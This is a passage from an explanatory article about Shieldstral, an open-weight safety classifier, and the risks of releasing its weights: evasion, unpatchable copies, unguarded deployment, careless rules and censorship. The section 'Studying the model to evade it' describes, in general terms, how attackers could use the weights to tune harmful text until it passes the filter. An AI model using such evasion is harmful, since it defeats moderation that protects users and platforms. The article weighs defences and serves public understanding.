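Open weights also make outside checks easier. The researchers who tested Shieldstral on Bluesky posts and chatbot conversations needed the weights to do so, and they found weaknesses that Mistral's benchmarks had not revealed. But testing doesn't show why the model goes wrong. If Shieldstral often flags harmless posts in one dialect, outsiders can measure the problem but can't trace it to particular training examples. Ponak calls it "an open evaluation question" how faithfully such models follow a supplied policy instead of what they learned in training.

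### Studying the model to evade it

The same access helps people who want to get harmful content past the filter. They can test different versions of a text in private and use the weights to calculate which changes lower its score the most. This costs very little, since Mistral's developer guide shows the model running on a free online machine with about 8 GB of graphics memory. With a hosted classifier, they would have to send each attempt to the provider, which could notice the pattern and block the account.

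NVIDIA replies that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers. Operators can also defend themselves by keeping their questions, instructions and thresholds secret, or by training the model further on their own data, so a text that passes on the attacker's copy may fail on the operator's. This should help, but probably not completely, because a trick that works on one version of a model may also work on a closely related one. No published test measures how much these defences help.

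Mistral also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version of Shieldstral, which operators have good reason to install, but those who don't will keep the weakness. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about powerful open models, which their developers can't revoke or update. The argument has less force for a small classifier, which can't plan an attack or write malware.

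### Leaving the guard off

Someone who runs an open chatbot on their own computer can choose not to use a guard model like Shieldstral, because it is a separate program that only produces scores. The Linux Foundation accepts the wider point that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control".

During the preview of Mistral Large 4, Mistral offered reduced moderation only to vetted partners, including security companies and state authorities. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without Mistral's moderation.

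People could already run open chatbots without filters, so Shieldstral doesn't create that problem. It gives operators who want a guard model a free one, which can help them prevent accidents and moderate their users, but it doesn't protect against an operator who wants to cause harm. An argument for releasing a powerful chatbot's weights therefore can't rely on the existence of a good open guard model.

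### Careless and censorious rules

An operator may also write a careless rule that leaves out a type of harm or flags far too much, as the ten questions on Bluesky probably did. A small forum may have nobody with the time or experience to test its wording, while a large provider can have specialists review its categories. The hosted service's fixed categories may therefore be safer for an operator who wouldn't test their own. ROOST's community of developers and moderators could help by sharing rules that work, but each operator would still need to test them on its own content.

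A government or company could use Shieldstral for censorship by asking "Does this post criticise the president?" and using the scores to delete posts. The model's design doesn't limit the questions to safety, and its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid this use. The usage policies for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 and Llama Guard 4 give their developers more grounds to object, but a developer is unlikely to find out how someone uses a private copy.

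Censors can already screen posts without Shieldstral by using keyword lists, human reviewers or general-purpose language models. Shieldstral offers them a cheap way to check many posts against a rule they can change at any time. It is unclear how much difference this makes, and the concern is based on what the model could do rather than on a reported case.

One advantage of written rules over categories built into a model's weights is that an operator can publish them. Users could then see which rule the system applied to their post and argue that it was the wrong one. But neither the licence nor the software requires operators to disclose their rules, and those with the most objectionable rules have the least reason to do so.
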